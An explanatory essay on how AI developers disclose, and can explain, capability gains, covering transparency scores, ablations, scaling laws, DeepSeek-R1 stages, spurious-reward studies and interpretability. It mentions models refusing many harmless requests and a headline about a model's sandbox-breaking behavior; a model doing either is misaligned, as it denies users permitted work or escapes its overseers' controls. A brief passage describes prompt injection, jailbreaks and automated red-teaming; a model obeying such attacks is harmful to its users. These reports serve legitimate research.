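| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Not given | Not given | 671 billion, of which 37 billion active | 32 billion |
| Training compute | Not given, but over 100,000 GPUs | Not given | 2.8 million GPU-hours | Calculable from size and data |
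| Data | Over 10 trillion tokens, with types of source | Types of source | 14.8 trillion tokens, with little on sources | The dataset itself |
| Method | General description | General description | Detailed description, with ablations | Code, settings and checkpoints |

Olmo 3 is the only one of the four models that an outsider with enough hardware could retrain with one thing changed to measure the effect. It is also much less capable than the two closed models, so explaining its gains does not explain theirs. DeepSeek published its weights and method but not its data, so nobody outside the company can test whether a gain came from better text.

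Even DeepSeek's compute figure of 2.8 million GPU-hours covers only the official training run and leaves out the earlier research and ablations. A rival trying to discover the same recipe would have needed more compute.

### Safety gains get fuller explanations

OpenAI explains some of Astra's improvements better than others. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that a model will read. In OpenAI's internal tests, 3.77% of these attacks succeeded against Sol and 0.21% against Astra. OpenAI attributes the improvement to more training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for instructions the model will wrongly obey.

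OpenAI also tested whether Astra's training against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules) worked on attacks that hadn't been used in that training. In one set of tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that had not helped generate training data, and Astra refused most of those prompts. This makes it less likely that the model had simply learned to recognise familiar attacks. However, OpenAI writes only that it "believes" the result reflects the training, and the card describes no version of Astra that lacked this training.

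In these cases OpenAI names the ingredient, describes how it works and tests whether the benefit extends to new attacks. For the much larger gains in mathematics and computer use, the launch announcement offers little beyond the general phrases. The difference may be innocent, because safety teams often build a particular defence for a particular failure, which makes the cause easier to identify, while a gain in mathematics may come from dozens of small changes throughout training. But OpenAI also has less to lose by explaining a defence, and customers are more likely to trust a defence they can understand.

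### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tried to measure how open AI companies are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company builds its main model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Each indicator has a definition, an explanation of what a company must disclose to satisfy it, and an example of an adequate answer. Companies could respond to their draft scores and publish more information before the scores were final.

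The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The five largest American developers in the study, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, as well as some that OpenAI did not. The two it missed covered rewards for finding bugs and the deletion of users' data, neither of which would help explain why a model improved.

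Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Nine indicators cover compute, including hardware, energy use and how a company allocates its computing power, and another twelve cover where the data came from. For each way of acquiring data, such as crawling, licensing or synthetic generation, a company has to name its top five sources. OpenAI's training summary for Astra names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and no private ones.

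Scores varied widely among developers that publish their models' weights. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher than those with large consumer products, possibly because business customers ask for documentation before they buy. The study covers too few companies to separate this effect from other differences between them.

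### How much did transparency really fall?

A fall of 17 points in one year needs the same checks as a capability jump. The researchers redesigned the indicators for 2025 and added some on data acquisition, how people use the models, and monitoring, which companies had little practice in reporting. A company could therefore have disclosed the same facts in both years and still lost points.

The list of companies also changed. Wan and colleagues scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time in 2025. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30. If Alibaba and DeepSeek each scored about that much, removing the three newcomers would raise the 2025 mean from 41 to between 45 and 46, so they would account for roughly five points of the 17-point drop. Some companies from the 2024 edition, such as Aleph Alpha, were also missing in 2025.

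Scores may also have fallen because fewer companies cooperated. In 2024 every company submitted a report, and these reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, more than any other. But Meta's and OpenAI's scores also fell, by 29 and 14 points, even though the researchers did not have to gather their information. For those two, either the new indicators were harder to satisfy or the companies had disclosed less.

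Some companies clearly disclosed less. In 2024 AI21 Labs published its main model's training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it published none of them. Redesigned indicators cannot explain why a company stops publishing a number, though one case doesn't show how common this was. Separating the effect of the redesigned indicators from that of reduced disclosure would require scoring the companies' 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators.

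The index also covers more than whether companies explain their models' gains. A company can earn points for its usage policy or energy figures, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean that it has explained why each of its models beats the last. Most indicators only require a developer to publish facts it already has, while an ablation requires it to run an experiment.

### Which details would help a rival?

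The most straightforward reason for withholding details is that some of them help competitors. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, built its Kimi K2 model in 2025 on an architecture close to DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot could take much of that design from DeepSeek's report instead of discovering it independently. Ablations are particularly valuable to a rival because they show which ideas failed as well as which worked, and a large failed experiment can use up weeks of computing time.

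The more fully a developer explains a gain, the more it helps rivals reproduce it, so its commercial interest conflicts with the public's interest in an explanation. If the developer of Model B published its ablation, rivals would know where to spend their own money, even without seeing any of the tasks. Critics who ask for full training explanations should acknowledge that they are asking for something of commercial value.

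The argument is much weaker for total training compute. A rival that learned the figure for Astra would still not know what OpenAI did with the chips, and Nvidia's chief executive has already publicised the rough scale of the hardware. But the figure would have some value. For a standard language model, training compute is about six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. If OpenAI published both compute and tokens, competitors could estimate Astra's active parameter count, and from that what an answer costs OpenAI to produce and how far it could cut its price of $50 per million output tokens.

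A developer that reports using little compute also reveals that more efficient methods exist, which is useful to rivals even before they find those methods. DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million GPU-hours showed that a strong model was possible with far less hardware than many had assumed. When investors reacted in January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

A range would avoid most of these problems if it were narrow enough to be informative. If a developer said only that it had used three to five times as much training compute as for the previous model, readers would know that compute had risen substantially, but competitors could not calculate the parameter count precisely. Waiting a year before publishing exact figures would also reduce the harm to the developer, since it would probably have replaced the model by then.

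### Imitation and legal risk

Developers also worry about unauthorised distillation of their models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers Anthropic's attempts to prevent it. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has strengthened its protections too. The threat is credible because a successful imitator avoids much of the cost of the original research.

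However, someone who distils a model needs its answers, and preferably its reasoning, but not its parameter count or training compute, so withholding those numbers does little to prevent distillation. A list of the tasks used in reinforcement learning would be more helpful, because it would suggest which questions to ask. Concern about distillation is therefore a good reason to withhold the tasks and the model's private reasoning, but not its size.

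Legal risk applies mainly to data sources. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, which Wan and colleagues cite as part of a wider wave of litigation. A developer that names every website and book collection in its training data makes it easier for potential claimants to build a case, and even a claim that fails is expensive to defend. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI ticked "other" instead of yes or no when asked whether it had licensing agreements with rights holders, and described broad partnerships that may include access to private archives.

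This reason for silence is understandable, but it protects the company more than the public. It also doesn't apply to every detail about the data. OpenAI could report how much synthetic text it had added since Sol without naming any copyright holder, although a competitor might find the proportion useful.

### Secrecy for the sake of safety

One safety argument for secrecy concerns dangerous abilities. In OpenAI's test with recent software vulnerabilities, Astra turned 39.0% of them into working attacks, compared with 5.5% for Sol. Anyone who knew exactly which training tasks had produced that gain could try to reproduce it without OpenAI's safeguards, so secrecy about those tasks seems justified. OpenAI also encrypts the saved copies of Astra and restricts access to them, because a thief with the weights would not need to know how the model was trained. Publishing a parameter count would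 not make it much easier to reproduce the gain or steal the weights.

The other argument is that openness lets every developer learn what the leader has learned, so the whole field advances faster and governments and safety researchers have less time to prepare. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to the use of its models. According to Mowshowitz, it added safeguards to Fable 5 that restrict requests related to developing frontier models. He considers its reasons legitimate, but complains that the safeguards for dangerous subjects block many harmless requests.

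It is difficult to judge how far this motive explains the secrecy, because commercial interest would lead to the same behaviour. A company would keep its best training methods from its rivals whether it wanted only to slow down a dangerous race or only to win it. The two motives would lead to different behaviour over safety techniques, which a company trying to slow the race would want its rivals to copy. OpenAI's relatively open account of its defences against prompt injection is therefore some evidence of that motive, but it is weak evidence because the account also helps to sell the model.

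Withholding the reasons for a gain on safety grounds also has a drawback for safety. Someone who doesn't know whether a gain came from more compute, better data or a new method cannot easily predict how soon the next one will come or which other developers could match it. Only a few companies could match a jump that required 100,000 chips, while many might be able to match one that required a clever set of training tasks.

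### Overlap between training data and tests

These arguments barely apply to one withheld detail, the overlap between a model's training data and the tests its developer reports. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this overlap. A developer could search its data for each benchmark's questions and publish how many it found, without revealing its model's size, its methods or the names of its sources. The GPT-4 report omitted many other details but included checks of this kind for the exams.

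A correction from November 2025 shows why such details matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, an early version of the ARC puzzle tests. Anthropic later corrected this to say that it had also trained the model on the public test set, and it replaced a chart of public test scores with results on a separate set that the model had not trained on. Readers of the first version had no way to discover the mistake, so they depended on Anthropic to find and admit it. A company that publishes no information about overlap between training and test data never has to make this kind of correction.

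## Can developers themselves tell which change produced the gain?

In the invented case, two extra rounds of post-training showed how much the larger base model and the new tasks each contributed. It is harder to separate the causes of a gain in real releases, because a developer may change dozens of things between one model and the next and usually trains the largest model only once. Its engineers mostly rely on ablations with small models, curves fitted to small training runs, and checkpoints saved during training.

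### Ablations on small models

Repeating a full-size pre-training run without one change (an ablation) would cost about as much as the original run. Developers therefore test the change on a small model and assume that the result carries over, as DeepSeek did with multi-token prediction. They run many such tests, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite estimates in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments now cost more than the final training run.

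Small ablations can mislead, however. Engineers choose training settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with many random combinations of these settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would include at least one good combination about 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger one. An engineer who tries four combinations with the old method and four with the new one may only be measuring which method happened to get better settings.

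The effect of a change can also depend on the model's size. Researchers took years to settle where to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a stable range. Lourie and colleagues found that putting them before each main computation, instead of after it, works better as models grow. Researchers who ran an ablation at only one small size could easily have missed this.

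Their largest test model had 268 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 2,500 times as many. Their advice also covers only changes to the model with the data held fixed, and they think experiments on data will probably need different techniques. This seriously limits how well the advice can help explain a new release, because developers usually change the data too.

### Scaling laws

Repeating an ablation at several sizes shows whether the benefit grows or shrinks. Developers summarise such results with a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss falls as training gets larger. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and it is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The most widely used formula is:

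L(N, T) = E + A/N^m + B/T^n

Here N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, m and n are constants estimated from small runs. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, since text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data.

If a developer splits training compute optimally between model size and data, the loss above E is proportional to compute raised to the power −mn/(m + n). If m and n were both 0.3, this power would be −0.15, and ten times as much compute would reduce the loss above E by about 29%.

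A developer can judge a new method by training small models with and without it, then fitting a curve of loss against compute to each group. If the new curve reaches every loss with half the compute, the method has the same effect as doubling the compute. If the curves meet as the models grow, the method won't help the full-sized model.

OpenAI used a simpler formula for loss, L(C) = aC^b + c, in which C is compute and b is negative. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and soon after GPT-4's training began, used it to predict the final loss accurately. OpenAI needed such forecasts because extensive tuning of a model that large was not feasible.

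OpenAI trained the small models with the same methods as GPT-4, so the curve showed only what more compute would do with those methods. Although the forecast was accurate, it could not show how much of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 came from compute and how much from better methods.

### Why predictable loss doesn't give predictable scores

Loss is only an indirect guide to what a model can do. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by extrapolating how the average logarithm of smaller models' pass rates changed with compute. This works only if the small models solve each problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, so it made no forecast for the ones where a new ability would have been most surprising. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts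 were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though weak models get some answers right. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve such benchmarks and found that the difficulty comes from how much probability models give to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has doubled the probability of the correct answer, so its loss on that answer is lower, but it picks the wrong one.

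To forecast the score, a developer would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters on a set of school science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When they counted only the probability given to the available options, the share fell to 40%, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The Brier score, which gives partial credit based on how confident the model was in each option, was no easier to predict than the probabilities it used. So the smoother metrics that helped with arithmetic in the debate over emergent abilities do not make every benchmark predictable.

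Later work has reached mixed conclusions. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues gives more reason for hope. It relies on an earlier finding that models pre-trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities. If so, a developer can compare two network designs by their loss and expect the one with the lower loss to do better on tests. But if the developer also changes the data, two models with equal losses may be good at different things. Pre-training loss also doesn't measure what a model gains later from reinforcement learning.

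### When two changes work together

Suppose a developer makes two changes, A and B, and has enough computing power to test every combination on the full-size model. A alone adds 5 points, B alone adds 5, and both together add 20. These measurements are exact, but they don't determine how much of the 20-point gain to credit to each change.

Suppose changes A and B each raise a model's score by 5 points alone, but raise it by 20 together. If the developer adds A first, A is credited with 5 points and B with 15. If the developer adds B first, the credit is reversed. Removing either change from the finished model lowers the score by 15 points, so the two losses add up to 30 points, more than the total gain. The gains from each change alone add up to only 10.

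One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the winnings of a group. It averages each change's contribution over every order in which the developer could have added the changes. Here A contributes 5 points in one order and 15 in the other, so its share is 10, and B's share is also 10. The shares always add up to the total, but very different situations can produce the same shares:

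| How the changes combine | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley share of each | Cost of removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Each helps the other | 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Either is enough | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

A rival that copied only A would gain 10, 5 or 20 points, depending on the row, but could not tell which if it knew only that A "accounts for half the gain". A developer that publishes each change's share of the gain should therefore also publish the results for each combination of changes.

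The number of combinations also grows quickly. Testing every combination of two changes requires four models, including one with neither change, and testing every combination of ten requires 1,024. Training results vary by chance, so detecting small effects would require training each model several times. No developer could afford this with its largest model, and most combinations remain untested.

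### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

Comparing checkpoints takes much less compute, because the developer has already trained them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*, gives a detailed example. DeepSeek created R1-Zero by training the base model of DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning alone, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The rewards depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

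Both scores come from the same model before and after one stage of training, so DeepSeek can credit that stage with the 62-point gain. The cause within that stage is less clear. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. DeepSeek attributes this to the new limit, which is plausible, because a model can't solve a problem if the software cuts off its response halfway. To measure the effect properly, DeepSeek would have to train a second copy from step 8,200 with the old limit.

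R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model with more training stages. It published scores for three intermediate versions.

| Version | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Aider-Polyglot (coding) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 12.2 | 24.7 |
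| Dev1 | Thousands of conversational examples | 59.0 | 6.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | About 800,000 examples of many kinds | 78.1 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and preferences | 79.8 | 53.3 | 87.6 |

How much of the mathematics score is credited to reinforcement learning depends on the starting point, as it did with A and B. Reinforcement learning added 62 points to the base model but only 15 to Dev1, which had already learned from worked examples. The two runs also differed in other ways, including the response limit and an extra reward for keeping to one language, but a reader who saw only the 15-point gain would greatly underestimate what reinforcement learning can do by itself.

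R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, at 78.8% compared with R1-Zero's 88.1%. The additional training stages raised user preference scores far more, with the final stage adding 25 points.

Some training stages combined several changes. DeepSeek attributes Dev3's improvement in coding to general text and software-engineering examples, but the same stage also included about 600,000 reasoning examples, so the table doesn't show the effect of each. DeepSeek did test the language reward in a separate ablation and found that it slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people found the answers easier to read.

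### What outsiders can test with Olmo

Outsiders can make similar comparisons with the Allen Institute's models. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025) covers the stages of pre-training and post-training separately, including reinforcement learning directly from the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, describes three lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models built from the same base. One specialises in explicit reasoning, another specialises in conversation, and the third skips supervised fine-tuning and goes straight to reinforcement learning.

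The third line shows what reinforcement learning can do without supervised examples, as R1-Zero did for DeepSeek. The older OLMo 2 has separate checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, so anyone can see at which stage a score rose. To find out which examples in that stage mattered, researchers would have to repeat it without some of them, and a model of this size is small enough for many research groups to retrain.

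### Gains from random rewards

Even comparing a model carefully before and after a stage of training can suggest the wrong cause for a gain. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 29.1 points, from 49.4% to 78.5%. The obvious explanation was that rewarding correct answers had taught the model mathematics. The researchers then repeated the training with different rewards, keeping everything else the same.

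| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: a 50% chance for any response | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. This happened only with Qwen models. Rewards given at random or for incorrect answers did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and the two OLMo models improved significantly only when the researchers rewarded correct answers.

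Part of the explanation is how Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered questions before this training. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code, which it could not run, and predicted the output. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to as much as 95.6%.

Shao and colleagues tested whether the code itself mattered by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but the same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The habit of writing code cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the model still gained as much on MATH-500 as before when the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

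How random rewards could strengthen any habit still needs explaining. The researchers trained the model with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. The model generates several answers to each question, and GRPO makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out on average.

Random rewards can change a model's behavior because GRPO limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. With random rewards, training tends to push the probability back up when it falls below the lower limit and back down when it rises above the upper limit. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 85%. Its upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, so on average training only pushes it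 up. A token with a probability of 50% has limits of 40% and 60% and can reach both. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most of the time.

Shao and colleagues checked this by removing the limits. Random rewards then no longer reliably improved scores, which rose or fell by chance from run to run. In the first version of their paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the February 2026 revision they present this bias as the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the effect as mainly a change in how widely the model spreads its choices, while *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes it to memorised answers that training makes easier to retrieve.

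### Leaked problems and low starting scores

Wu and colleagues also suspected memorisation. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the remaining text exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the model had seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training.

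They then generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen and repeated the reinforcement learning. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and reversed rewards made it collapse rapidly. Shao and colleagues' results on competition problems fit this pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the models' training data, every reward that did not use the correct answers added less than five points.

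This does not prove that memory explains the whole gain on MATH-500. Long sums with decimals are a different kind of task from competition problems, and AIME has only 30 questions a year. The two explanations may also overlap. Wu and colleagues noticed Python code in some of Qwen's answers to incomplete problems, and suggest that the training data included problems with worked solutions. If so, writing code may partly be how the model recalls a solution.

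Another objection is that the reported starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised tests had. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly. A Graphcore blog post about the research, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, gives the corrected starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as 64.3%, about 15 points higher than the paper's figure.

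With this starting score, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5. These figures are rough because the scores come from different test set-ups. Still, much of the original gain seems to have come from the model learning to handle the test's format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the questions come in the official chat format. Shao and colleagues report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

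### What a closed developer can find out

A developer that had trained Qwen only with correct rewards would have seen a large gain and could have given an honest but mostly wrong explanation for it. Only a second training run, designed to fail, revealed the problem. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a standard check, along with tests on several model families.

Closed developers can run these checks on their own models, in some respects better than outsiders can. Wu and colleagues had to infer from Qwen's answers that it had seen the test problems, while Alibaba could search its training data for them. A developer also has its earlier checkpoints, its failed experiments and the forecasts it made before the main run. When OpenAI credits a gain to pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, it probably has the model's scores from before and after each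 stage, and small ablations for many of the individual changes.

From this evidence, a developer can say that a stage added 15 points to a particular checkpoint, or that a method helped a model a tenth of the size. To say what percentage of the whole gain came from better data, the developer must first choose a rule for dividing credit among the changes. Asking how the new model would have scored with the old data requires no such rule, but for the largest models, finding the answer could take another training run as expensive as the first.

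## Can researchers see inside a model why it improved?

A complete set of ablations would show the developer of Model B which training changes raised its score, but not what those changes did to the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that out by studying the computations inside neural networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn of a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, which may widen as models grow. Researchers have explained a few sudden improvements in detail, but only in very small models.

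### What a mechanistic explanation needs

To explain a jump mechanistically, researchers have to identify a component of the network, show that changing it changes the ability, and show that it formed when the score rose. Suppose researchers switched off the units in Model B that trace errors between files, and the model then failed. They would still have to check copies of the model saved during training to find out whether those units took on this role while the model trained on the new tasks.

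Finding relevant information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from the model's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes a text. A probe might be able to tell from the activations whether a program contains a bug, even if the model never uses that information. A complex probe may even compute the answer itself. Barez and colleagues cite a result in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match any network, even an untrained one, to the algorithm researchers hoped to find.

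Researchers can get stronger evidence by removing a component and seeing whether the ability disappears, or by copying its activity into another run and seeing whether the ability appears. They also call removal an ablation, but this kind is done on a finished model without retraining. If the ability survives the removal, the component may still matter, because large networks often hold the same information in several places.

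Timing matters because a component that the old model already had can't explain the new model's gain by itself.

### Induction heads

The first detailed case came from Anthropic. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how models learn from the text they are given. Language models usually predict later tokens in a passage better than earlier ones, because they have more context. The researchers measured this in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th.

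In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early on.

Induction heads were the components that appeared in the same period. An attention head is a part of the network that lets a model use information from earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely. During this period, models became much better at completing the name "Dursleys" after its first appearance in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

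An induction head normally depends on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the one before it. Single-layer models therefore can't form induction heads this way, and they never showed the sudden gain. Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that each head could combine information from neighbouring tokens, which made the earlier head unnecessary. With this change, single-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning, and in small models built only from attention layers it removed almost all of it.

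For the small models, the researchers could identify a component, test its effect by removing it, and tell when it formed. Their evidence for large models was much weaker. They had not removed heads from their full-scale models, and they had only 15 saved copies from the training of each one, so the induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning may not have appeared as close together as they seemed to. More than 75% of the final in-context learning appeared during the same period as the induction heads, but something else may have formed then too, such as a general ability to combine information across layers, with induction heads as only one result.

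### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to solve new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of all possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

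The researchers worked out the network's entire method. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles by combining their sines and cosines:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. In this formula, w is 2πk/113, and k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. If k were 1, the correct answer 7 would score 1 and the neighbouring answer 8 would score 0.998, so a small error could put 8 ahead. The network instead uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the five cosines add up to 5 for the answer 7 and about −2 for 8.

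Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, but removing everything except those five reduced its loss by 70%.

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure how far the network had developed it. For one measure, they kept only the five frequencies in the output and calculated the loss. For the other, they removed those frequencies and calculated how much worse the network did on its training examples. Together, these measures revealed three stages:

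| Passes through the training data | What happened inside the network | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorised the training examples | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It gradually built the method based on angles | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It lost most of what it had memorised | Fell suddenly |

The network had therefore built the general method well before its score rose, but the answers it had memorised still interfered with its answers to new pairs. Weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks the weights, gradually removed the memorised answers because they needed larger weights than the general method did. Without weight decay or a similar setting, grokking did not occur.

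This differs from the jumps that disappeared when researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic. Loss already includes partial credit, but the loss on new pairs also stayed high for thousands of passes before it dropped. Researchers could see the gradual change only with a measure based on the network's own method. Induction heads were almost the reverse case, because the model's attention heads changed abruptly while its overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

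Judging by its dimensions, the network had about 227,000 weights. DeepSeek-V3 has roughly three million times as many. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues note that their measures apply only to this kind of task and could not have predicted when the jump would come. They chose the five frequencies by examining the finished network, so the measures could explain the jump only afterwards.

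### How a crosscoder compares two models

Nobody can fully analyse a large model, so some researchers look only for what changed between two models, an approach called model diffing. This may be easier than explaining a whole model, especially when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because fine-tuning uses far less compute than pre-training and probably changes the model less.

Comparing the models unit by unit doesn't work well, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore try to break activations down into features, patterns that ideally each stand for one concept, such as a request for medical advice. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a separate small network that finds one set of features for both models.

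Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes in their activations from a chosen layer. It describes them with a short list of active features, each with a strength, and then tries to rebuild each model's activations from that list:

- base model's activations ≈ the sum of each feature's strength × its base vector
- chat model's activations ≈ the sum of each feature's strength × its chat vector

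A feature's strength is the same for both models, but it has a separate vector for each model. If the two vectors are about equally long, both models use the feature. If the vector for the base model is close to zero, the crosscoder uses the feature only to rebuild the chat model's activations, and researchers may conclude that chat training created it.

### Differences that aren't real

That conclusion is often wrong. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The original type of crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were not specific to it.

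The errors came from the way crosscoders were trained. To keep the list of active features short, training penalises each feature in proportion to its strength and the combined length of its two vectors. If a concept is present in the base model but matters less there, the penalty can shrink its base vector to zero. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into one feature for the chat model and another for the base model. A shared feature with two vectors of length 1 has a combined length of 2, and so do two separate features with one such vector each, so the penalty is the same for the correct description and the incorrect one.

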